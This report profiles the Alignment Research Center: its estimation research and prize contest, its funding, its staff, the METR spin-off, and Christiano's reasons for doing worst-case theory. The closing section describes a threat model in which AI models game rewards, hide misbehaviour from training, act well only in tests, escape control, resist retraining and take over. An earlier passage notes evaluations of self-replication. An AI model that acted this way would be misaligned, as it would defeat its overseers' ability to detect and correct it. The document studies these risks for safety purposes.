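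These models are the closest thing so far to the test that Matolcsi proposed and Christiano largely accepted, which is to find a single method that explains several networks trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC has not passed that test. ARC doesn't ultimately need people to understand the explanations, because an algorithm will read them, but its researchers also don't yet have an algorithm that can find the explanation of a 432-parameter model.

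As one way forward, Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part, to which the existing methods might apply. They think finding the structured part will probably require access to the training process, and they leave the details to future work.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC knew that its methods broke down as networks got deeper, and in May 2026 it invited outsiders to improve them. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the task, which is to estimate the average of each output of a random ReLU network, given its weights and a fixed computing budget. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models and allowed any method, including sampling, though it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

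AIcrowd, which ran the contest, multiplied each entry's squared error by the share of the budget it used, down to a set minimum. Lower scores were better. The first main phase offered $50,000 in prizes and the second offered $100,000. ARC changed the shape of the networks between rounds.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | ARC's third-cumulant method, apparently combined with learned networks |
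| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2, as of September | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Cumulant methods, by one contestant's account |

Sampling did best in Phase 1, as the organisers acknowledged in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published entries with help from a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. Many of the strongest entries ran the network on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. One contestant proved that, in an idealised model of very wide networks, no fixed set of 66,048 or fewer inputs with positive weights could reduce the error by more than about 0.02% compared with the best sets already in use. Further gains would have to come from more efficient computation or from methods that adapt to the particular network.

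Team Puffi entered both a sampling method and a mechanistic one. The sampling entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, and the mechanistic entry scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times worse. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* says of the mechanistic entry that "we do not do great with this submission". It still cut the error of ARC's own third-cumulant method by 77% on a test set of 30 networks, using a small number of constants fitted to other networks.

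The team's sampling entry also borrowed from the mechanistic approach. It calculated the averages at the ninth layer analytically, compared them with the sampled ones, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This lowered the error by about 18%. A developer who only wanted the most accurate estimate would probably combine the two methods this way. The drawback for ARC is that any such correction still depends on samples, so it offers no protection against behaviour that never appears in them.

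For Phase 2, ARC made the networks wider and shallower, which it said was to make cumulant methods more competitive. This would help if Wu and colleagues are right in their conjecture that the error of a method that tracks cumulants up to order K is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. The change from Phase 1 reduced L/n by a factor of eight, which lowers this bound by a factor of 512 when K is 3. The new ratio, 1/64, is the same as that of the four-layer networks on which ARC's method had already beaten sampling.

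*Everything we tried*, a report by 504aldo, a one-person team in about tenth place, gives a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ for a cumulant method and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling, which makes the cumulant method more than 200 times better. ARC's published third-cumulant algorithm would have exceeded the computing budget 3.7 times over, so 504aldo had to find a way to do nearly the same calculation with less computing.

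504aldo also found that a large part of the fourth-cumulant calculation could be replaced by the covariances multiplied by a single number for each layer. This roughly halved the error with almost no extra computation. 504aldo fitted the numbers to eight example networks, and nobody has explained why the method works, so it is a useful pattern without the kind of explanation ARC is looking for. Claude wrote all of the code, while 504aldo chose what to try and ran the experiments.

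These are public standings from 10 September, and submissions stayed open until 17 October. They don't determine the winners, because AIcrowd bases the prizes on a separate run with networks that contestants have not seen. A contestant on its forum gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The September scores do show that outsiders could make ARC's approach much more efficient within a few weeks, on networks whose shape suits it.

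ARC wanted the contest to improve its understanding as well as produce high scores, so it set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the entry that taught it the most. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* warned that it was less interested in heavy sampling, fitted constants and opaque code written by language models. Contestants asked for a round with trained networks, but ARC thought this would be hard to design because people could use large amounts of computing power in advance to learn how weights relate to outputs, and might win without analysing any network mechanistically.

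### From estimates to a safer model

Under the plan in Winer's overview, developers would detect structure as it entered a model's weights during training. They would turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator, add a description of the inputs the model would receive, and calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure. They would then train the model until that chance was acceptably small.

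ARC has made the most progress on the estimators, though its proofs cover only random networks. In its work on detecting structure, it is still searching for a good toy example. If ARC can find a short recipe for producing a network, as Winer suggests, the actual weights may look like a typical product of that recipe. The estimator could then treat them as random draws from a different distribution. This would turn a hard problem about one particular network into the kind of average-case problem that ARC already knows how to attack.

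ARC has barely started on realistic inputs. Its theorems assume inputs drawn from a simple mathematical distribution, but a chatbot receives whatever people type. Developers can't work out from the weights how many users want help with homework, so they have to learn this from samples of real inputs. Winer thinks this is compatible with distrusting samples of the model's behaviour. Gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world's data in that way unless somebody has poisoned it.

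Winer gives a simple case in which the two kinds of reasoning work together. A network's inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown centre. Developers can use samples to estimate the centre, then calculate the network's average output over the whole curve. This gives a smaller error than running the network on the same samples and averaging the results. He expects the advantage to carry over to much more complicated data if the matching sampling principle is true. By June 2026 ARC had broken the subject into a list of specific technical questions but had spent very little time on them.

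The pipeline also needs a mathematical definition of what to train for. The definition would have to score a model's outputs or the resulting state of the world, but it wouldn't have to be fast or practical to compute. Winer favours something close to the 2021 report's idea, in which the AI leaves hard questions to the person its user later becomes. The score would have to reward making the world better by that person's judgement, rather than changing that judgement. Winer suspects that ARC's tools could train a model to do this if they work at all, but he doesn't expect anyone to be able to test this for years.

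## Who paid for ARC, and what did they believe?

ARC sells nothing, so it depends on donors. It received $20.2 million in contributions between its founding in 2021 and the end of 2024. Its investments earned $112 over the same period, according to Siviq, a website that republishes American tax filings. American charities can leave donors' names out of the public copies of their annual tax returns, and ARC does. Most of what outsiders know about its backers comes from the backers' own grant lists.

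Those lists name two main supporters. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. As of November 2025, it listed two grants to ARC. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, has given considerably more through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises panels of outsiders to recommend grants to him.

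Records show three other backers. The Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX* (2022) discloses a grant from the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) lists a grant for a retreat for winners of the ELK contest. The charity database Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* reports a grant from Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects.

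| Date | Backer | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | General support |
| 2022 | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000 | Not stated; ARC later returned it |
| July 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | $72,000 | Retreat for ELK contest winners |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 over two years | General support |
| Second half of 2022 | Tallinn, through SFF | $2,179,000 | General support |
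| First half of 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF | $3,247,000 | ARC Evals |
| Before mid-2024 | Effective Ventures USA | $1,500,000 | General support |
| Second half of 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | $197,000 | General support |

Most of these dates are for decisions, and the money sometimes arrived later. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*, an entry on the website of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, dates the larger Open Philanthropy grant to November 2022. But Granted's *Alignment Research Center*, which draws on the foundation's tax returns, puts the payment in 2023.

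Public records list two more grants, but adding them would probably count the same money twice. Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) announces $1,401,000 for ARC Evals, and Cause IQ lists $1,846,000 for the same team from the charity Founders Pledge. The two grants total exactly $3,247,000, the amount SFF lists for ARC Evals in the first half of 2023. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so the two charities most likely each paid part of his grant.

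Effective Ventures' $1.5 million grant to ARC is harder to trace, because the record doesn't show who chose to make it. Effective Ventures often passed on money that other people had given it, and Cause IQ describes the grant's purpose only as "General Nonprofit Support".

Without the FTX money, the table adds up to $8.7 million, or about 43% of what ARC received. The donors of the other $11.5 million are unidentified. The gap is widest in 2024, when ARC took in $5.2 million and the only named grant was Tallinn's $197,000. ARC counts three quarters of its income as "public support", a tax category that includes money from other public charities, even when a single rich person supplied it. The figure therefore doesn't mean that ARC has thousands of small donors.

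ARC also received help that is not counted in its income figures. Donors gave it services and the use of facilities worth about $709,000 in 2023 and $455,000 in 2024. According to ARC's returns, Christiano worked 60 hours a week in 2022 and 40 in 2023, and took no salary in either year. At the salaries ARC advertised for researchers in 2022, two years of his time would have cost between $300,000 and $800,000, though he spent some of that time running the organisation.

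### The FTX grant

FTX collapsed in November 2022, after its executives had used customers' deposits for other purposes. ARC had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier that year and had spent little of it. ARC announced that the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors" and that it would set aside the full amount until the money could be returned responsibly.

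ARC's accounts for 2022, as Intellispect reproduces them, include a liability of exactly $1.25 million. The amount matches the FTX grant, although the accounts don't name FTX. This suggests that ARC recorded the grant as money it owed rather than as income. The liability was gone by the end of 2023. In a 2024 update, ARC said it had returned the grant to the FTX bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

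ARC called this "a particularly straightforward decision" because it still had most of the money and "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". Open Philanthropy may have been one of them. Its second grant was for the same amount as the FTX grant and dates from the month FTX collapsed. Neither organisation has said that one grant replaced the other. If it did, Open Philanthropy may have been deciding whether to rescue an organisation it already supported, which requires less enthusiasm for the research than deciding to support it for the first time.

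### What ARC spent the money on

ARC's tax returns give its income and spending for each year, and from 2023 they also split programme spending between theory and evaluations. The figures for 2021 come from Grantable, those for 2022 from Intellispect, and the rest from Siviq.

| Year | Income | Total spending | Theory | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $475,650 | $153,352 | No split | No split |
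| 2022 | $4,466,022 | $1,425,170 | No split | No split |
| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | $938,180 | $4,163,939 |
| 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183 | $1,880,951 | $6,639,582 |

Half of ARC's spending in 2024 was a single grant of $4,553,935 to METR, the evaluations team that had just become a separate charity. ARC transferred about $4.48 million in cash and $77,000 in other assets, and gave the purpose as "Program Spin-off". Most of what ARC appears to have spent on evaluations that year was therefore money METR had not yet spent.

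Over the four years, $10.8 million of the $20.2 million went to evaluations, including the transfer to METR. In 2023 and 2024, ARC spent $2.8 million on theory and $1.7 million on management and fundraising. It also spent $1.6 million in 2021 and 2022 that its accounts do not break down by purpose, and it had $3.3 million left at the end of 2024. Even if all of that $1.6 million had gone to theory and ARC spent all of its remaining money on theory too, the total for theory would be $7.7 million, well below the $10.8 million for evaluations.

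METR has also found it easier to raise money. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists revenue of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million for 2024. METR's net assets at the end of the year equaled its surplus for the year, so it must have started with nothing and counted ARC's transfer as revenue. Subtracting that transfer leaves about $9.1 million from other sources, almost five times what ARC spent on theory that year. Donors gave much more to evaluations, but not necessarily because they doubted the theory. METR had a much larger staff to pay, and a handful of theorists with low computing costs may not have needed more money.

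### Which grants were for theory

Most of the named grants were for general support, so their timing is often the only clue to whether the donor meant to pay for theory.

The $475,650 ARC received in 2021 was almost certainly for theory, since ARC began its evaluations project the following year. Nobody has identified the donors. Open Philanthropy gave $265,000 in March 2022, just after ARC finished collecting entries for the ELK contest. Not long before, Christiano and Xu had been its only researchers. The grant was close to the $274,000 ARC awarded in prizes, but Open Philanthropy described it as general support and did not mention the contest. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $72,000 explicitly for people who had done well on ARC's theoretical problem.

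Tallinn's $197,000 is the clearest case of a backer paying for theory. SFF ran that round in the second half of 2024, and METR had left ARC in May, so only the theory work remained to support. METR applied separately and received $204,000 in the same round.

These sums come to about $1 million, of which $534,000 came from named backers. Tallinn gave $3.2 million specifically to ARC Evals. Another $4.9 million (his 2022 grant, Open Philanthropy's second grant and the Effective Ventures grant) could have been for either programme. By the end of 2022 ARC had hired six people for evaluations, so a donor looking at it that winter would have seen two quite different projects.

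Granted lists the purpose of the larger Open Philanthropy payment as "research related to AI alignment". That description fits ARC's theoretical work better than its tests of what models can do, but it could cover almost anything ARC did.

### Funding since 2024

Little is public about who has paid for ARC since 2024. Open Philanthropy's list had no new grant to ARC by November 2025, and SFF lists none in its 2025 or 2026 rounds. SFF publishes only the grants it recommends, so ARC may have applied and been turned down, or not applied at all.

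ARC's theory programme and overheads together cost about $2.4 million in 2024. At that rate, its $3.3 million in savings would have run out in the spring of 2026, though they might have lasted until the autumn if overheads fell sharply after METR left. ARC was still publishing research in December 2026 and had offered at least $150,000 in prizes that year, so it has very probably found new money. Its new funders may be the best evidence of who supports the theory for its own sake, because they gave when ARC no longer had an evaluations team.

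### What Open Philanthropy believed

Open Philanthropy published only a sentence or so explaining each grant. In March 2022 it said ARC was developing alignment strategies that industry could adopt "today" and that could scale to future systems. In November it again emphasised "techniques that could be adopted in existing machine learning systems". It did not mention proofs, worst cases or eliciting latent knowledge.

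Open Philanthropy's wording closely follows ARC's own. In its 2022 tax return, ARC said it was developing a strategy that companies could adopt now and that would keep "scaling gracefully to future ML systems". Open Philanthropy may have agreed with this description, but repeating it reveals little about what the funder thought. The wording does show that Open Philanthropy presented the work as a contribution to ordinary machine learning, which reflects the prosaic forecast rather than optimism about alignment.

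Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, explained his views in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* in December 2022, a month after the second grant. He thought the effort to avoid disaster could easily go either way. He hoped that researchers would learn to read what goes on inside AI systems, that developers could limit what the systems do, and that some AIs could keep others in check. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he argued that the world might avoid catastrophe even with mediocre precautions. He was more hopeful than many people who worried about AI, but he was not clearly a tractability optimist, since he thought the outcome could go either way.

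Cotra gave a darker account in her July 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She predicted that AI would likely take over if companies relied on training by human feedback and made only simple efforts at safety. She did not say that better countermeasures would fail, and her prediction shows why she might want to fund alignment research. In 2021 she had also published a case for experiments on aligning models that outperform people in narrow areas, and by the end of that year she had co-authored ARC's theoretical report, so she evidently supported both experimental and theoretical work.

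Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers disagreed about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. In 2023, Open Philanthropy announced the essay contest in which Pope later won a first prize. It also published the judges' estimates, which ranged from about 5% to about 50%, of the chance that people would lose control of AI and suffer an existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Like other risk estimates, these combine the technical problem with other questions, such as how governments will respond.

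#### Ties to ARC

Open Philanthropy's support may have had as much to do with personal ties as with beliefs. ARC's 2022 return lists Karnofsky as its secretary and treasurer, working one unpaid hour a week. He was therefore an officer of ARC when Open Philanthropy, which he co-led, made both its grants to ARC. He left ARC's board in April 2023. Another board member, Daniel Dewey, had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy as a programme officer for risks from AI, and Christiano had been one of its technical advisers.

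These ties could explain the grants regardless of anyone's view of theory. Open Philanthropy knew and trusted Christiano, and would probably have supported whatever he chose to work on. The $1.5 million over about three years was a small sum to risk on a researcher of his standing.

The same ties make it less likely that Open Philanthropy misunderstood what it was funding. Cotra had helped write the ELK report, and Karnofsky had entered the contest to solve its central problem. Many donors who give general support know only roughly what the researchers do, but these two knew in detail. As a board member, Karnofsky could also have objected if he had thought the work was pointless. The ties therefore make the grants weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy favoured theory over other work, but stronger evidence that it was willing to pay for theory.

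Moskovitz's later giving suggests that this willingness extended to researchers other than Christiano. In SFF's 2026 round he gave $1 million to Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, $435,000 to a research programme led by Sam Eisenstat and hosted by MIRI, and $166,000 to technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network. These grants total $1.6 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's two grants to ARC, and the work they fund is further from real machine learning than ARC's. SFF's recommenders helped choose the grants, so the grants are weak evidence of Moskovitz's own views on alignment.

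### What Tallinn believed

Tallinn, ARC's largest identified backer with $5.6 million in grants, is harder to describe as an optimist. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Someone might want a pause because they think alignment is solvable but needs more time, so his signature does not show whether he was optimistic about alignment.

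His other grants suggest he thought alignment might fail. In the round that gave ARC $2,179,000, he also gave $170,000 to a project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs. In 2024 he supported another called AGI Inherent Non-Safety. He pledged up to $1.6 million to MIRI in 2025, on condition that it raised money from other donors, and in 2026 he gave about $1 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems. But he also led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021 and supported experimental groups such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI. He seems very worried and unsure which approach will help.

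The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method also makes it hard to infer Tallinn's opinions from his grants. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes how twelve recommenders estimated the value of giving each applicant more money, then discussed and revised their estimates. Tallinn specified how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software combined these judgements into proposed grants, which he could adjust before approving them.

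The recommenders did not agree about ARC. The six on the main track accounted for $142,000 of its $197,000. Three on a freedom track added $16,000, three on a fairness track added nothing, and the rest came from an average of everyone's estimates. The main track's recommenders included Scott Alexander, whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, had published the essay on ELK two years earlier. The grant that was most clearly for theory was partly the choice of people whose individual votes and views on alignment are not public.

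Tallinn gave ARC much more before 2024. ARC's $2,179,000 was the largest grant in its round, more than twice the next largest, and the $3,247,000 for ARC Evals was the largest in the following round. When ARC had only theory to offer, it received about 1% of the $19 million recommended. Since then, his support for METR has grown to $775,000 in 2026, with up to $1.4 million more in matching funds. This pattern is consistent with Tallinn being more interested in evaluations than in theory, but ARC also had $3.3 million in the bank at the end of 2024, so the recommenders may have thought it needed little.

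### What the FTX Foundation believed

The FTX Foundation came closest to stating an optimistic view in numbers. In September 2022 the Future Fund, its main programme for such grants, announced a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through misaligned AI, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. This estimate excludes other risks from AI. Because the fund gave an 85% chance of avoiding that outcome, it probably expected alignment to succeed, though it may also have been counting on regulation or luck.

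ARC returned the money, so the foundation paid for very little of the research. But the foundation decided to support ARC in the same year it published that estimate, and the later bankruptcy does not change what it believed at the time. ARC's statement about the grant does not give the month or the purpose, however, and by the end of 2022 a supporter of ARC could have been hoping for better evaluations.

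## Who did the work, and how did theory and evaluations divide the organisation?

ARC started with one person, Christiano, and had two teams by the end of 2022. He left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and spent a few months planning, setting up the charity and doing some theory alone. When he announced ARC that spring, he thought there was a good chance the theory would bring big improvements in alignment within a few years.

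In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session he held on 30 April and 1 May 2021, Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely to work on conceptual and theoretical problems. He would probably have gone sooner, but he had ended up managing the alignment team after his colleague Geoffrey Irving left. Several other people left OpenAI at about the same time as Christiano, which he said was not a complete coincidence, but he would discuss only his own reasons. He was still interested in applied work and recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do it. The alignment team was continuing under Jan Leike.

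He hoped to hire about two researchers in 2021 and, if things went well, to double the staff every one to two years. He would have been surprised to want to stop growing before the staff reached ten. The first recruits would probably be theorists. He had not decided whether to expand the theory team after that or branch out, and said the choice would probably depend on how the theory went. He could imagine his own research changing his mind about theory and leading him to make his first hires in another area.

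Mark Xu joined Christiano, and in early 2022 they were still the only researchers. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, which describes a slightly later stage, lists three researchers (Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton), with Kyle Scott handling operations. Eric Neyman says he came as an intern in 2022. He helped write that year's paper on the presumption of independence.

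### ARC Evals becomes METR

ARC branched out into evaluations. Beth Barnes, who had shared one of the ELK prizes, led ARC Evals, which had six recruits by the end of 2022. With the three theorists, ARC had about nine people, so it was growing faster than Christiano had planned, and most of the growth was in evaluations.

The team tested whether a model could copy itself to new servers and obtain computing power without human help. The evaluators judged that neither GPT-4 nor Claude could do this yet; METR's *Research* dates its update on these tests to 17 March 2023. In *Engineering Lead*, a job advertisement, METR takes credit for making such tests routine and notes that AI companies promised the White House they would run them.

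The two halves soon separated. According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to become independent "in the coming months", and on 4 December it took the name METR. It left ARC in May 2024. METR called its time at ARC an "incubation period", which suggests that its leaders regarded ARC as a temporary home but doesn't explain why the arrangement ended.

The organisations remained close and share an office in Berkeley with Redwood Research. Christiano sat on METR's board and advised it, but METR now lists him as no longer affiliated. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the ELK report while at Open Philanthropy, is on METR's technical staff. Barnes and Cotra both did notable work on ELK before choosing evaluations, so ARC did not simply split into theorists and experimenters.

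### Two changes of leader

On 16 April 2024, four months after ARC Evals became METR, the US commerce secretary named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that evaluates advanced models (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute*, 2024). METR changed leaders ten days later, when Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes moved to head of research.

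Hilton led ARC while Christiano was away. Christiano was technical lead at the institute and then at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to his website. He apparently still took some part in ARC's research, since ARC credited him as a collaborator on work it published before he officially returned.

Christiano returned as executive director in the summer of 2026, most likely in July or August. His announcement mentions GPT-5.6, on which METR published an evaluation on 26 June, and advertises a job with an application deadline of 1 September. Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. Christiano said ARC's agenda would be his main focus for six months, but he kept a government advisory role that took one day a week.

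In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced on 9 September that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls his former employer, OpenAI. The Foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government work, he withdraws from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In November, Patel still introduced him as the head of ARC.

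### Five or six theorists

The theory team has grown since 2021, but much more slowly than Christiano expected.

| Date | Theory staff |
|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 1 researcher |
| Early 2022 | 2 researchers |
| After Hilton joined | 3 researchers |
| 2025 | 5 permanent staff, plus up to 4 temporary |
| May 2026 | 6 full-time researchers |
| 20 September 2026 | 5 full-time researchers |

If ARC had hired two people in 2021 and then doubled every two years, the slower of his two rates, it would have had twelve by the end of 2025. The 2025 count comes from ARC's job advertisement, *Researcher*, and may include someone in operations, in which case ARC had only four permanent researchers.

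In September 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer as its researchers, and Harshita Khera in operations. Scott had moved from running operations to being treasurer. Since Christiano, ARC's founder, had only just returned, he was probably not one of the six researchers in May. If so, ARC lost two of those six in about four months.

Neyman, George Robinson and Xu are missing from the September list. At the end of July, Neyman's website still described him as an ARC researcher looking for an algorithm to learn explanations of surprising behaviour in neural networks. Unless the site was out of date, he left in August or September. It is unclear where he went.

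Robinson left ARC but continued its research agenda. MATS's *George Robinson* describes him as an independent researcher in London who wants to lead a group there on a theoretical approach to interpretability. He is also a mentor in MATS's winter 2026 programme, where his projects include estimating by analysis what researchers usually estimate by random sampling, finding heuristic explanations for mathematical statements, and extending the no-coincidence principle. ARC's staff list therefore understates how many people work on its ideas, though a few fellows on short projects do not replace a full-time researcher.

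Outsiders also contribute. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was among ARC's collaborators in May 2026. For one earlier report of its results, ARC credited a mix of staff, visitors and collaborators, naming six people, including Robinson and David Matolcsi.

### Whom ARC hires

ARC mostly recruits people trained in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Robinson studied algebraic number theory at Oxford. Neyman wrote his doctoral thesis at Columbia on how to reason about uncertainty with limited information, communication and computing power. Christiano's doctorate is in statistical learning theory.

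The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has changed its other requirements for researchers. Its notice *ARC is hiring!* sought people who could design algorithms and prove theorems, and who understood the alignment problem well. By 2025 ARC would hire researchers who had never worked on alignment, explaining that its research had reached concrete problems in mathematics, theoretical computer science and machine learning. Experience running machine learning experiments was welcome but not necessary.

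Applicants take a three-hour test of mathematical and computing puzzles at home, have a short phone call and spend a day at the office. Most people without an established research record would then come as visiting researchers for one to three months. ARC expected to offer about half of its visitors a full-time job. A typical researcher spends a quarter of the week working with others and the rest alone, much as in a university mathematics department. Staff also meet weekly to discuss which problems deserve attention, and ARC wanted newcomers to help with this because the team was small.

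The visitor scheme could have enlarged ARC quickly. With four visitors at a time, each staying three months, ARC would have hosted sixteen a year and offered jobs to eight. The headcounts show no such growth. ARC may have hosted far fewer visitors, made fewer offers or had offers declined, and departures would have offset some of the hiring.

### Why METR grew and the theory team did not

Even without a published headcount, METR's hiring, funding and output show that it has outgrown the group that housed it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the organisation as "investing heavily in hiring", and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study in which its staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and tested Anthropic's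 and OpenAI's systems for monitoring their own AI agents. Much of this work must be repeated whenever a company builds a new model.

This demand explains METR's growth well. It explains the size of the theory team only if theory and evaluations competed for the same people or money. They did to some extent, as the careers of Barnes and Cotra suggest, but ARC could have hired mathematicians with no interest in evaluations. No company yet needs a mechanistic estimate before it can release a model, so nobody was pressing ARC to produce more estimates.

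A lack of money is a weaker explanation. ARC's savings at the end of 2024 would have paid eight more researchers for a year at $400,000 each, the top salary it advertised in 2025. A careful director might still hesitate to offer eight permanent jobs with only a year's salaries saved, particularly when few donors had paid specifically for theory. But ARC was advertising for staff, so it could evidently afford to hire some.

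There is more evidence for a shortage of suitable people. In 2021 Christiano complained that few people did theoretical work on aligning machine learning systems. He thought there was about an even chance of finding an algorithm that, on paper, looked like it should align powerful models. Most people around him were doubtful but glad he was trying, an attitude that might bring donations but few colleagues. Mathematical skill alone also doesn't make someone productive at ARC. Matolcsi worked there for more than a year without feeling that he understood how Christiano and Xu thought.

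ARC may also have chosen to grow slowly. When Christiano announced it in 2021, his immediate goal was a small team that did productive theoretical work. He expected it to grow further, depending on how well the theory was going. Neyman wrote in 2025 that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first arrived in 2022. By his account, progress was therefore slower in the earlier years, so a director following the 2021 plan would have had less reason to expand then. This fits the timing, but Christiano was in government for part of the period, and the headcounts cannot show whether Hilton was following Christiano's plan.

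When Christiano returned, he wrote that people in AI safety undervalued this type of work. He could have meant donors, potential recruits or both. The evidence is better for a shortage of people than of money, but it does not rule out a deliberate decision to wait.

### Growing with the help of AI

Christiano also announced that ARC would probably grow rapidly over the following months. He was looking for a chief of staff and an automation lead, and planned another round of researcher hiring. On 20 September, ARC's staff page listed one fewer researcher than in May and neither of the new posts, though applications for the automation job had closed less than three weeks earlier.

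The automation lead would build systems that let AI models attempt difficult mathematical research, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. They would also test new models as they came out and work with ARC's researchers to decide which parts of their work to automate first. The salary was $200,000 to $600,000, and the top of that range was 50% more than ARC had offered researchers a year earlier.

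The job suits ARC's research unusually well, because much of it consists of proposing conjectures and looking for proofs or counterexamples. An OpenAI model has already disproved one of ARC's conjectures. If ARC can get such results routinely, five researchers could investigate far more ideas than five could in 2022, though they would still have to decide which conjectures matter for alignment.

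## Why would someone who expects existing methods to work still do worst-case theory?

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he thought that existing methods of alignment and control could probably keep working until AI was broadly superhuman. He put the chance that they break down before then at 20–30%. By "break down" he meant that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He chose to prepare for that less likely case, and his argument in *Returning to ARC* has five premises:

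1. Existing methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman.
2. If some of them break down, the rest probably will too.
3. Slowing AI development would then buy months or years, not decades.
4. Researchers can do much of the thinking about a replacement in advance.
5. ARC's approach is the most promising single replacement.

The danger he describes begins with models that already take unintended actions to succeed at a task. Developers can penalise the bad behaviour in training, but this may only teach a model to avoid being caught. A powerful model might escape human control to cheat without a penalty, and it would then have a reason to stop people from noticing and retraining it. A model with long-term ambitions could be harder to spot, because it would behave well in every test if it wanted developers to deploy it widely.

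Christiano expects methods to fail together because they share assumptions. Many researchers adjust the details of training so that models behave well in new situations, but none of these adjustments will work if capable models end up pursuing whatever training rewards regardless of those details. Monitoring and control depend on people being able to recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out, and many control methods could fail once people can no longer do this. Better detection of misalignment helps only if developers have a good response to what they find.

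He thought the world would probably not manage to delay uncontrollable AI by four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He expected any delay to be chaotic, with people mostly focused on immediate threats. AI could help, but its conceptual research might still be "slop" that only looked good in the short term.

He also doubted that researchers would learn much by waiting to see how their methods fail. He saw no conceptual difference between a model that hacks into Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models) to get a reward and one that tries to take over the US government. But if the dangerous behaviour is just a larger version of what models do now, experimenters can study it now too, so the similarity is a reason to start early but not to prefer theory.

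Christiano thought that the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding of AI systems rather than follow his own approach. He believed he had undervalued that understanding in 2016. He wanted only "a bit of effort" to go into fundamentally new methods.

### What the numbers imply

Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and use those explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Including some smaller benefits, he estimated that the next few years of ARC's work would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

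That is a cut of 0.4 percentage points. If all of it came from the 10% chance of full success, the benefit of succeeding would be:

0.4 points ÷ 0.10 = 4 points

Success would have to lower the risk from 20% to 16%. But ARC's current work deserves credit only for success that would not have happened without it. If starting now raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, success has to lower the risk by 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8 percentage points, from 20% to 12%.

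Whether this is plausible depends on what causes the takeovers, and Christiano did not give a breakdown. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, 20 end in a takeover. Existing methods break down in 24 of the 100, and 12 of those 24 end in a takeover. The other eight takeovers result from poor use of workable methods. If ARC's success helps only where existing methods break down, it has to prevent four of the 12 takeovers there, or eight if starting now adds only five percentage points to ARC's chance of success.

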